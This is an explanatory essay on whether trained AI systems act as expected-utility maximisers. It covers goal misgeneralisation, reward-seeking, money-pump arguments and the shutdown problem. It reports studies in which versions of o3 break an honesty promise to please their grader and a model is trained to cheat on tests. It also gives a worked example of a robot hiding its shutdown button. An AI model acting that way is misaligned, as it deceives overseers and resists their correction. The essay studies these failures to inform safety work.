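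The formula for each training step includes the reward, but the finished robot calculates its probabilities from w alone. Training therefore moves w towards higher expected reward without necessarily producing a robot that represents reward. Each step can directly strengthen only actions the robot has taken. AIXI would use a delusion box, but training has not reinforced tampering in a robot that never tampered with its reward sensor, though the robot might still generalise to tampering from something else it learned.

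Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without any internal representation of reward. Turner strongly disagrees with the common expectation that very capable trained policies will be reward optimizers. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of the environment.

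The writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* starts from this exchange and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it. For a system that plans by comparing predicted rewards, gwern is clearly right. For a policy-gradient system, the formula does not fully settle the question. The network need not represent reward, but if working out what will earn reward helps on many tasks, training will strengthen that computation along with everything else that helps.

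### Search programs and language models

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, comes close to being an explicit maximiser. Before each move it searches possible continuations, uses a neural network to estimate the expected result from the positions it reaches, and favours the moves that lead to the best estimates. Those estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar positions, but the programmers wrote the rules of the game into the search, so when the search reaches the end of a game, it determines the winner by those rules.

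Developers train a language model in stages rather than writing a rule of that kind into it. Pretraining, which some researchers view as an approximation to universal prediction, teaches the model to continue text. Developers then collect people's judgements of the model's answers and train a second network, the *reward model*, to imitate those judgements. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as the environment for the next stage of training. Levine lists two further stages that developers have added in recent years: training to shape the model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks whose answers a program can check.

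The chat assistant that people use can run without the reward model. If it has goals, they are somewhere in its weights, and all of these training stages together put them there. It may well search over possible futures, for example by writing out several plans and comparing them, but the standard it uses to compare them also came from training.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments designed to show a trained agent competently pursuing the wrong goal, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded. The researchers built real versions of Mikulik's imaginary maze from simple video games that generate new levels automatically.

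In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava more often.

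The reward was correct, but as in Mikulik's maze, it fitted two goals equally well in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better at test time. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Both remedies are easy to apply, but developers can use them only against a confusion they have already thought of.

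Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A further game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. This wastes time if the agent values only opening chests, but if it values keys, it may be wasting nothing, and the coherence argument gives it no reason to change.

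One of the CoinRun results shows that a trained network can include an explicit estimate of value that its own actions do not maximise. The training method produces an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic looks like a stored measure of how good each situation is, so it is a plausible place to look for the agent's utility function. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. An agent that maximised the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

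To test whether an agent was pursuing a goal or repeating habits, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two explanations predicted its path through a small grid world: that it was heading for a particular square, or that it was following a policy with no goal. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from a new place. As with other measures of goal-directedness, the result depends on the list of possible goals, which here contained only "reach this square" for each square. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring agents on both the real goal and the suspected substitute. Its agents could still earn reward for the substitute goal, although that goal had played no part in their training.

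### Which goals persist

Researchers have since used mazes to study how goals form. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned one target, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each object first in 100 attempts per pair.

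Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Under this model, an agent that picks crosses over rings 73% of the time, and rings over plusses 73% of the time, must pick crosses over plusses 88% of the time. The model cannot fit an agent with circular preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

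So training by reward produced something like a ranking, which included objects the agents had never been rewarded for reaching. This is some support for representing trained systems as maximisers, but it concerns only the transitivity axiom. The agents chose between objects, not lotteries, and the scores reflect how reliably an agent picks one object over another. An agent that picks crosses over rings 99% of the time might still refuse to risk losing a ring for the chance of a cross.

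The rankings also depended on the whole history of training. The agent remained attracted to features of the first target, such as its shape, after learning a second target that lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues offered a gem and a line chose by colour, so such results may not carry over from one setup to another.

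Levine asks for a theory that predicts a system's effective utility function from its training, and Brown and Young also built a small version of one. It gives each feature a hidden value and simulates how training would change those values. After they fitted it to agents with one target, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the targets did nearly as well, so the theory may not yet capture the effects of order properly. All these results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with each agent trained only once.

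### Models that track their grader

Unlike a maze agent, which sees only the maze, a language model is trained on text about how developers train language models, so it can form beliefs about what its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's point that a system can earn high reward without any concept of reward. They call a model *reward-seeking* only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

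Seeking the grader's approval and following the developers' intentions produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. If each copy then does what its own grader is described as rewarding, the difference in behaviour must come from the copies' beliefs about the grader.

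The documents need to cover both parties because models use what they read about one to draw conclusions about the other. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

The main subjects were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training.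 Training a separate open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that gwern's argument applies to some real systems, even if the policy-gradient formula doesn't require it to. There is also some evidence from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

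This evidence is far from showing that a model has a utility function equal to reward. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with context, and they tested it mainly on coding, where they expected it to be strongest. Their method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Those two models could behave very differently when no grader is present. More training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns as much reward as one that shares its developers' goals.

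### Systematic and random errors

All these experiments look for a goal behind a system's mistakes, but a mistake may have no goal behind it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in AI systems is systematic and how much is random. They split it into

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose a robot is meant to stop at a door. If it always stops 3 metres past the door, its average squared error is 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it stops 3 metres short half the time and 3 metres past the other half, the error is again 9, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. If it stops 1 metre past half the time and 5 metres past the other half, the error is 13, of which 9 is bias and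 4 is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 0.31.

They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the same split for probabilities. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share of errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

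In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

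Critics objected to the measure and to the conclusion. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that larger models were actually more coherent in most of the settings tested. The measure is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it does not reflect the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it is almost perfectly accurate. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

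*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. Questions that take more reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty could explain the main result. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a much larger share of their error was random. However, a model may also reason for longer because it is already confused, in which case the length would be a symptom of the randomness rather than its cause.

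The measure also depends on which target the researchers choose. A robot whose only goal is to stand in the sun would stop at a different point in the corridor each morning. If the researchers assumed it was trying to stop at the door, its behaviour would look largely random, even though it pursues a single goal perfectly.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that systems that optimise a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible systems of this general kind, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But training does not pick systems at random, and the forecast needs only approximate maximisers, which are much less rare than perfect ones. The tested models also all date from 2025. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. Random errors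 have therefore not stopped systems from working coherently for longer.

The paper's own caveat seems to me the strongest reason for caution about its conclusion, if one puts it as follows.

Bias arises either because the system misses the objective it was trained on or because that objective differs from what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective and the developers' intentions did not differ meaningfully in their tasks. Where the two do differ, they worry that this difference would become the main source of error, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. The o3 experiments are closer to that case, since the grader rewarded behaviour the developers did not want.

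### Competent agents and models of the world

An expected-utility maximiser needs beliefs as well as goals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which keeps choosing well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision to reconstruct the model.

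Suppose arriving on time is worth 1 to a robot, arriving late 0.6 and falling 0, and that its chance of a safe trip on dry stairs is 0.9. Experimenters wet the stairs with probability α, tell the robot the value of α, and raise it until the robot switches to the long way. If s is the chance of a safe trip on wet stairs, a robot that chooses well switches when

$$0.9(1-\alpha) + s\alpha = 0.6$$

If the switch comes at α = 3/7, s must be 0.2. Repeating this with other changes recovers the rest of the model, including which variables affect which. The recovered model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and approximate if its choices are slightly worse than optimal.

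The calculation works only because the experimenters know that arriving late is worth 0.6. If it were worth 0.75, the same switch would imply that s is 0.55. Richens and Everitt assume the utility function is known, and their theorem recovers the beliefs that go with it. The theorem also covers only single decisions that don't change the relevant parts of the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. The term "world model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can contain one implicitly. Here it means an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and chooses its actions accordingly. If it achieves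 every goal of up to n stages at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, then its policy determines each P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.042 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one that succeeds half as often. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

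The proof gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action shows which way it expects to be easier. For example, a robot could be told to take the stairs ten times and aim for either no falls or at least one. It could then be told to aim for either at most one fall or at least two. If it always picks the more likely result, and it chooses "at least one" and then "at most one", its chance of falling on each trip must be between about 7% and 16%. A longer series of trips narrows the range.

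Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent need not have learned any of these probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and can always get from any state to any other, which rules out a robot that breaks permanently on the stairs. It shows that someone could extract the model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

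This result recovers facts about the real environment, whereas a representation theorem such as Savage's recovers only beliefs that fit the agent's choices. It also doesn't assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern or Savage axioms, which Richens and colleagues say current agents do not satisfy.

However, the theorem does assume something close to maximisation. If achieving a goal has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0, expected utility equals the probability of success, so an agent that meets the theorem's condition already comes within a known factor of the maximum for every goal it is given. The theorem derives the agent's beliefs from this competence, but not its goals, which are supplied from outside. A robot that can climb or avoid the stairs on instruction must contain a model of them, but the model is the same in both cases and does not determine what the robot would do without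 an instruction.

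## 2022–2026: Whether avoiding exploitation requires the axioms

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't use the VNM axioms, but the coherence argument depends on the premise that an agent that violates any of them is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's examples support this premise only for agents that don't look ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough attempt to support it for agents that do. The book defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality, using agents that know every offer in advance.

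### Pumps that work despite foresight

Suppose the robot that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A holds A, and a trader announces three offers. The robot may pay a penny to end the trading. If it refuses, it may swap A for B. If it refuses that too, it may swap A for C.

The robot reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. If it refused B, it would therefore end up with C. It prefers B to C, so it would take B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with B, so it pays the penny if it values A over B by more than a penny. It could have kept both A and the penny by refusing all three offers.

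Gustafsson builds a similar pump against violations of independence, and it works on Allais's choices. In Yudkowsky's version, the player prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but before a coin toss prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose the player holds the 45% gamble, which becomes a 90% chance of $5 million if the coin lands tails. A trader offers to go away for a penny. If the player refuses and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to swap the 90% chance for a certain $1 million. The player foresees accepting the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to taking a 50% chance of $1 million. The player prefers the 45% gamble, so pays the penny to keep it.

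Both pumps assume that an agent compares only the options it still has and ignores what it gave up earlier. An agent that plans to refuse every offer, and sticks to the plan, loses nothing. Gustafsson replies that this is irrational, because the agent must act against its own preference when the last offer comes. The reply is reasonable as a claim about rationality, but it matters less for a forecast, because developers might build a machine that keeps to its plans.

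Neither pump relies on completeness, but they don't establish the full transitivity or the stronger form of independence that the theorem requires. Gustafsson's arguments for those conditions and for continuity all use completeness. If the case for completeness fails, an agent could still have reason to avoid circular preferences and Allais's choices, but no argument in the book would show that it should maximise expected utility.

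### What counts as a gap

Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can survive a slight improvement to one of the options. Gustafsson points out that without some difference of this kind, completeness would have no practical content, because we could relabel every case of indifference as a gap without making the agent easier to exploit.

An agent's preferences aren't incomplete just because it has never compared two options. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but can work out any sum that someone enters. In the same way, an agent has complete preferences if it would rank any two options once it compared them. So limited memory doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having complete preferences.

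### The completeness pump

Let A be the apple, A− the apple minus a penny, and B the orange. The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A and knows that it will face up to two choices:

- **Node 1:** keep A and stop, or swap A for B and go on to node 2.
- **Node 2:** keep B, or swap it for A−.

At node 2 the agent prefers neither option, so it may take either. At node 1, going on leads to B or to A−. The agent does not prefer A to B, so its preferences don't clearly forbid going on. But if it goes on and then takes A−, it has paid a penny for an apple it already had. An agent that tossed a coin at each node would do this a quarter of the time.

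This pump allows a loss but does not force one. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would stop at node 1, because continuing cannot lead to anything it prefers to A and might lead to something worse. A second pump uses this caution to force a payment. The gap must be wide enough that the agent has no preference between the apple and the orange even if one of them costs a penny or two.

| Node | Option that ends the trading | Alternative |
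|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the apple and pay 1 cent | Go on to node 2 |
| 2 | Keep the apple and pay 2 cents | Go on to node 3 |
| 3 | Swap the apple for the orange | Go on to node 4 |
| 4 | Swap the apple for the orange and pay 1 cent | Keep the apple |

The agent again works backwards:

- At node 4 it might take either option.
- At node 3, going on might therefore leave it with the orange minus a cent, which is worse than the orange, and cannot leave it with anything it prefers to the orange. A cautious agent takes the orange.
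- At node 2, the choice is then between the apple minus 2 cents and the orange. It might take either.
- At node 1, going on might therefore leave it with the apple minus 2 cents, and cannot leave it with anything it prefers to the apple minus 1 cent. A cautious agent pays the cent.

The agent could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) states that violating completeness at most permits an agent to pursue a dominated strategy. This is true in the two-node pump, but in the four-node pump an agent that accepts all of Gustafsson's assumptions has to pay.

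### Thornley's policy

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited for the coherence argument shows that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Arguments from unfavourable bets constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, but Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness and so mistakes a lack of cycles for transitivity.

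Money-pump arguments link violations of the axioms to losses, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley rejects one of these assumptions using a simple policy under which an agent never picks an option it ranks strictly below one it passed up earlier.

In the two-node pump, an agent that has given up A will not take A−, so it keeps B. In the four-node pump, an agent that reaches node 4 has turned down the orange, so it will not accept the orange minus a cent and keeps the apple. Continuing from node 3 or any earlier node is therefore safe. The agent ends up with the apple or the orange and pays nothing.

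Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X, which is worse than A, and Y. Under the policy, it must take Y. This would go against its preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and kept A.

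Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that Petersen has since formalised this answer as a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They add that many decision theorists reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. These theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without creating an inconsistency.

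Gustafsson discusses a closely related policy, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and concedes that this policy blocks the argument for completeness. The objection is that the agent has no reason to follow it, because at node 4 the orange is gone and the agent's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. This may show that rationality does not require the policy, but it does not show that a capable machine will lack such a policy, which is the claim the coherence argument depends on.

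### Replies to the policy

Yudkowsky answered Thornley by offering to supply the missing theorem. He argued that an agent with circular preferences can be led to lose money through a series of trades, which was supposed to establish transitivity. If the agent has no preference between two goods, it won't object to swapping them, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle. Adding the complete class theorem would then give a coherence theorem.

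Thornley replied that the penny argument shows only that preferences aren't cyclic, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. The second step also assumes that an agent with a preferential gap, meaning it can't rank two options, will accept any swap between them, whatever it gave up earlier. An agent following the policy sometimes refuses such a swap because of what it gave up earlier, so Yudkowsky's reply works only against agents that ignore their past choices.

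Thornley's defence is weaker if agents don't foresee the trades they will be offered. A commenter on the essay proposed offering A or C to a robot that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If the robot takes C, a trader can charge it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. A robot that foresaw these trades would take A at the start, but one that didn't could lose two cents. Thornley later became less convinced that predictions about machines should assume they know their future trades. Without that assumption, there is some reason to expect machines to have transitive preferences.

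#### Gaps that close with experience

Several critics objected that the policy gradually completes the agent's preferences. An agent that gave up A for B will afterwards refuse to trade B for A−, as if it preferred B. Once the agent has enough experience, an observer might be unable to tell it from an agent with complete preferences.

Thornley accepts part of this, but thinks it matters whether an agent completes its preferences at the outset or only as it meets particular choices. An agent that refuses A− after giving up A might still take either A or B in a fresh choice between them. The objection also holds only if the agent remembers its refusals and applies them to later, unrelated decisions. Even then, two copies of the same machine could behave differently because they received the same offers in a different order, so we would need to know each one's history to predict what it would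 do.

#### Trees with chance events

A stronger objection concerns decisions that depend on chance. Suppose a robot delivers letters and parcels and has no settled exchange rate between them. It is like a committee of two members who must agree, as in the representation by sets of utility functions. One member values a parcel as much as one letter, and the other values it as much as five letters.

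A coin toss decides which offer the robot receives. On heads, it can deliver one more parcel but two fewer letters, and on tails, one more parcel but four fewer letters. The members disagree about both offers, so the robot has a gap in each case and might refuse on heads and accept on tails. But both members would prefer it to accept on heads and refuse on tails, which gives the same one-half chance of an extra parcel and sacrifices two letters instead of four.

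The coin lands only one way, so a robot that looked only at the offers it had actually turned down would not notice the mistake. It must apply Thornley's policy to whole plans, including what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. Thornley argues that a robot with a model of its future choices can do this. It won't choose the worse plan if it knows that a better one is available, and if it doesn't know, the loss comes from ignorance and gives it no reason to change its preferences.

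This answer succeeds, but the critics are partly right. A robot that avoids such losses across many chance events has to accept cheap parcels before expensive ones, much like Robert in Yudkowsky's hospital. Within that one plan, it will seem to have a price for parcels. The critics still need a further argument that it will use the same price in its next plan.

#### Trading towards completeness

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with gaps in their preferences would often have a reason to remove them. If such an agent is modelled as a committee, its members can make a deal before they know which offers will arrive.

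Suppose that on heads the robot can gain a parcel for two letters, and on tails it can gain four letters for a parcel. Measured in letters, the offers are worth the following to each member:

| | Heads: gain a parcel, lose 2 letters | Tails: lose a parcel, gain 4 letters | Average if the robot accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member who values a parcel at 1 letter | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Member who values a parcel at 5 letters | +3 | −1 | +1 |

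If each member blocks the offer it dislikes, the robot does nothing and both get 0. If they agree in advance to accept both offers, each expects to gain the equivalent of one letter. The robot then behaves as if a parcel were worth between two and four letters, which narrows the gap.

The argument works only if the agent can bind itself in advance and has probabilities for its future offers. It also requires independence, because the members must judge the deal by its average. Whichever way the coin lands, the robot ends up with a trade it does not prefer to doing nothing, so an agent that accepts Negative Dominance would not strictly prefer the deal. Lederman's apples and oranges example has the same structure. The earlier example, with parcels at two and four letters, avoids this objection because the better plan there replaces one outcome with a better one at the same probability.

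Thornley also objects that Wentworth and Lorell's setting has a far-sighted optimiser choosing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. A far-sighted agent could plan its trades without changing its preferences, and human developers, who are also far-sighted optimisers, could decide to build an agent with gaps in its preferences. Thornley still thinks that people who built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding how it worked, could well get something close to an expected-utility maximiser. But Thornley disputes that money pumps would turn a powerful agent into one if it started out as something else.

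### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them. The premises are that a money pump supports each axiom (*Exploitability*), that advanced AI will not be exploitable (*Avoidance*), and that knowing a system acts like an expected-utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do (*Informativeness*).

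An agent can violate continuity without being exploitable. A delivery robot violates continuity if it would rather be late than accept any chance of a fall, however small. A trader could charge the robot a penny to remove a 10% risk of falling, or the same penny to remove a 0.001% risk. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money-pump argument, since the robot pays a fixed price for a benefit that can be arbitrarily unlikely. But the penny buys a lower risk, so the robot suffers no certain loss. Bales gives the example of an AI that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It might pay to avoid any chance of that suffering, yet still refuse a stranger who demands £100 to prevent it, because the stranger may be lying and the AI may have better uses for the money. The coherence argument could do without continuity, but the remaining axioms constrain behaviour less.

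The case against avoidance bears more directly on real machines. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because outsiders rarely exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

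Consistent preferences protect an agent only from traders who know its preferences, have the right goods to offer and want to exploit it. Gustafsson sets aside how likely an agent is to meet such traders, because his book asks what is rational in any possible situation, but a forecast of AI behaviour has to consider that likelihood. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences could still lose money to fraud, threats or someone who understands the stock market better. Developers might protect an AI more by improving its knowledge of finance than by making its preferences consistent.

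Bales also describes how an inconsistent AI can have a reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor would instead prefer A to C. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would see as paying for the worse option. This weakens Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems will remove every inconsistency they find.

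Satisfying the axioms can also require more computing power than an agent has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara, who showed that an agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms reasonably quickly for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others. A robot choosing which of 50 errands to run can decide on them one at a time if the value of each doesn't depend on the others, but if every combination has its own value, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to compare. In hard cases like this, an agent can approximately maximise its utility and violate the axioms, or satisfy them by maximising a simpler function that may be far from its original one.

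This difficulty is a good reason not to expect perfect maximisers, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it would disappear if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Thornley's policy also requires looking ahead through every plan, so the difficulty counts equally against a perfectly unexploitable agent with gaps in its preferences, and a machine of either kind would have to approximate.

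Saying that an AI system maximises expected utility does not help us predict its behaviour because, as Shah argued, some utility function fits any behaviour. Bales thinks that we could make the claim informative by restricting the utility functions, for example to simple ones, but that we would then be relying on knowledge about AI that the axioms do not supply. We can still make a weaker forecast, that developers and competition will push AI systems towards consistency, mostly in situations that they meet often and where inconsistency causes large losses.

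### Agents that lack a preference about shutdown

If capable agents don't need complete preferences, developers could deliberately build agents with incomplete ones. Thornley is mainly interested in the *shutdown problem*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Thornley's version as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

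The shutdown problem is hard when an agent has a preference between carrying on and being shut down. Suppose carrying on has a utility of 10 for a delivery robot and being shut down has a utility of 4. If the robot leaves its shutdown button alone, someone will press the button with probability 0.5. The robot can lower the probability of shutdown to 0.1 by hiding the button, or raise it to 0.9 by pressing the button itself. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 7, hiding it 9.4 and pressing it 4.6, so the robot hides it. If the robot preferred being shut down, it would press the button. Thornley proved a general version of this result from assumptions weaker than the VNM axioms.

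Making the robot indifferent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it is indifferent between five deliveries in a one-hour run and five in an eight-hour run. It prefers six deliveries in eight hours to five in eight hours. By transitivity, it must prefer six in eight hours to five in one hour, so it has a reason to hide the button if that could gain it one extra delivery.

Thornley proposes giving the robot preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers six deliveries in eight hours to five in eight hours, and four in one hour to three in one hour, but it has no preference between any one-hour run and any eight-hour run. One extra delivery no longer gives it a reason to keep running. If hiding the button would mean one fewer delivery, the robot also has a reason not to hide it, because each possible run would then be worse than a run of the same length in which it left the button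 visible.

#### Training the gap

Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in 2024. The agent plays repeated rounds in a small grid world, where it collects coins and can choose a shorter or a longer run. Its score for each round is the number of coins it collects divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The training method reduces the score each time the agent repeats a run length.

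In a simplified version, each earlier run of the same length multiplies a run's score by 0.9. If an agent collects everything it can and chooses the long run four times, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44. If it chooses each length twice, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 3.8. The method therefore rewards agents for varying the length while collecting as many coins as possible in each run, and the agents learned to do both.

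We would expect an agent with a gap in its preferences to choose at random, but we would expect the same of an indifferent agent. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. If the longer run contains an extra coin, an agent with a gap should still vary its run length, while an indifferent agent should choose the longer run. Grid-world agents are also very different from a general-purpose assistant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it unclear how to build in incomplete preferences at scale.

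The dispute about money pumps affects whether the gap would last. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an agent that can modify itself may make trades that lead it to exchange long runs for short ones at a fixed rate, and then it will care about the button. Thornley's own policy can also create a temporary preference. Suppose the robot has turned down six deliveries in eight hours and must now choose between five in eight hours and three in one hour. The policy rules out the long run, so the robot reliably picks the short one. Developers would have to check that ordinary sequences of choices don't create such preferences.

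#### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform worse, imposing a high "safety tax". The delivery robot could perform worse if it had no preference between short and long runs, because it might not give up a delivery to avoid a fall down the stairs that would end its run.

Thorstad also questions how hard the original problem is. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the resulting lotteries, not about whether it has interfered with the button. An agent could care directly about interfering, or its preferences could depend on what people ask of it. Thorstad's example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked, even though it prefers eating the thing to leaving it.

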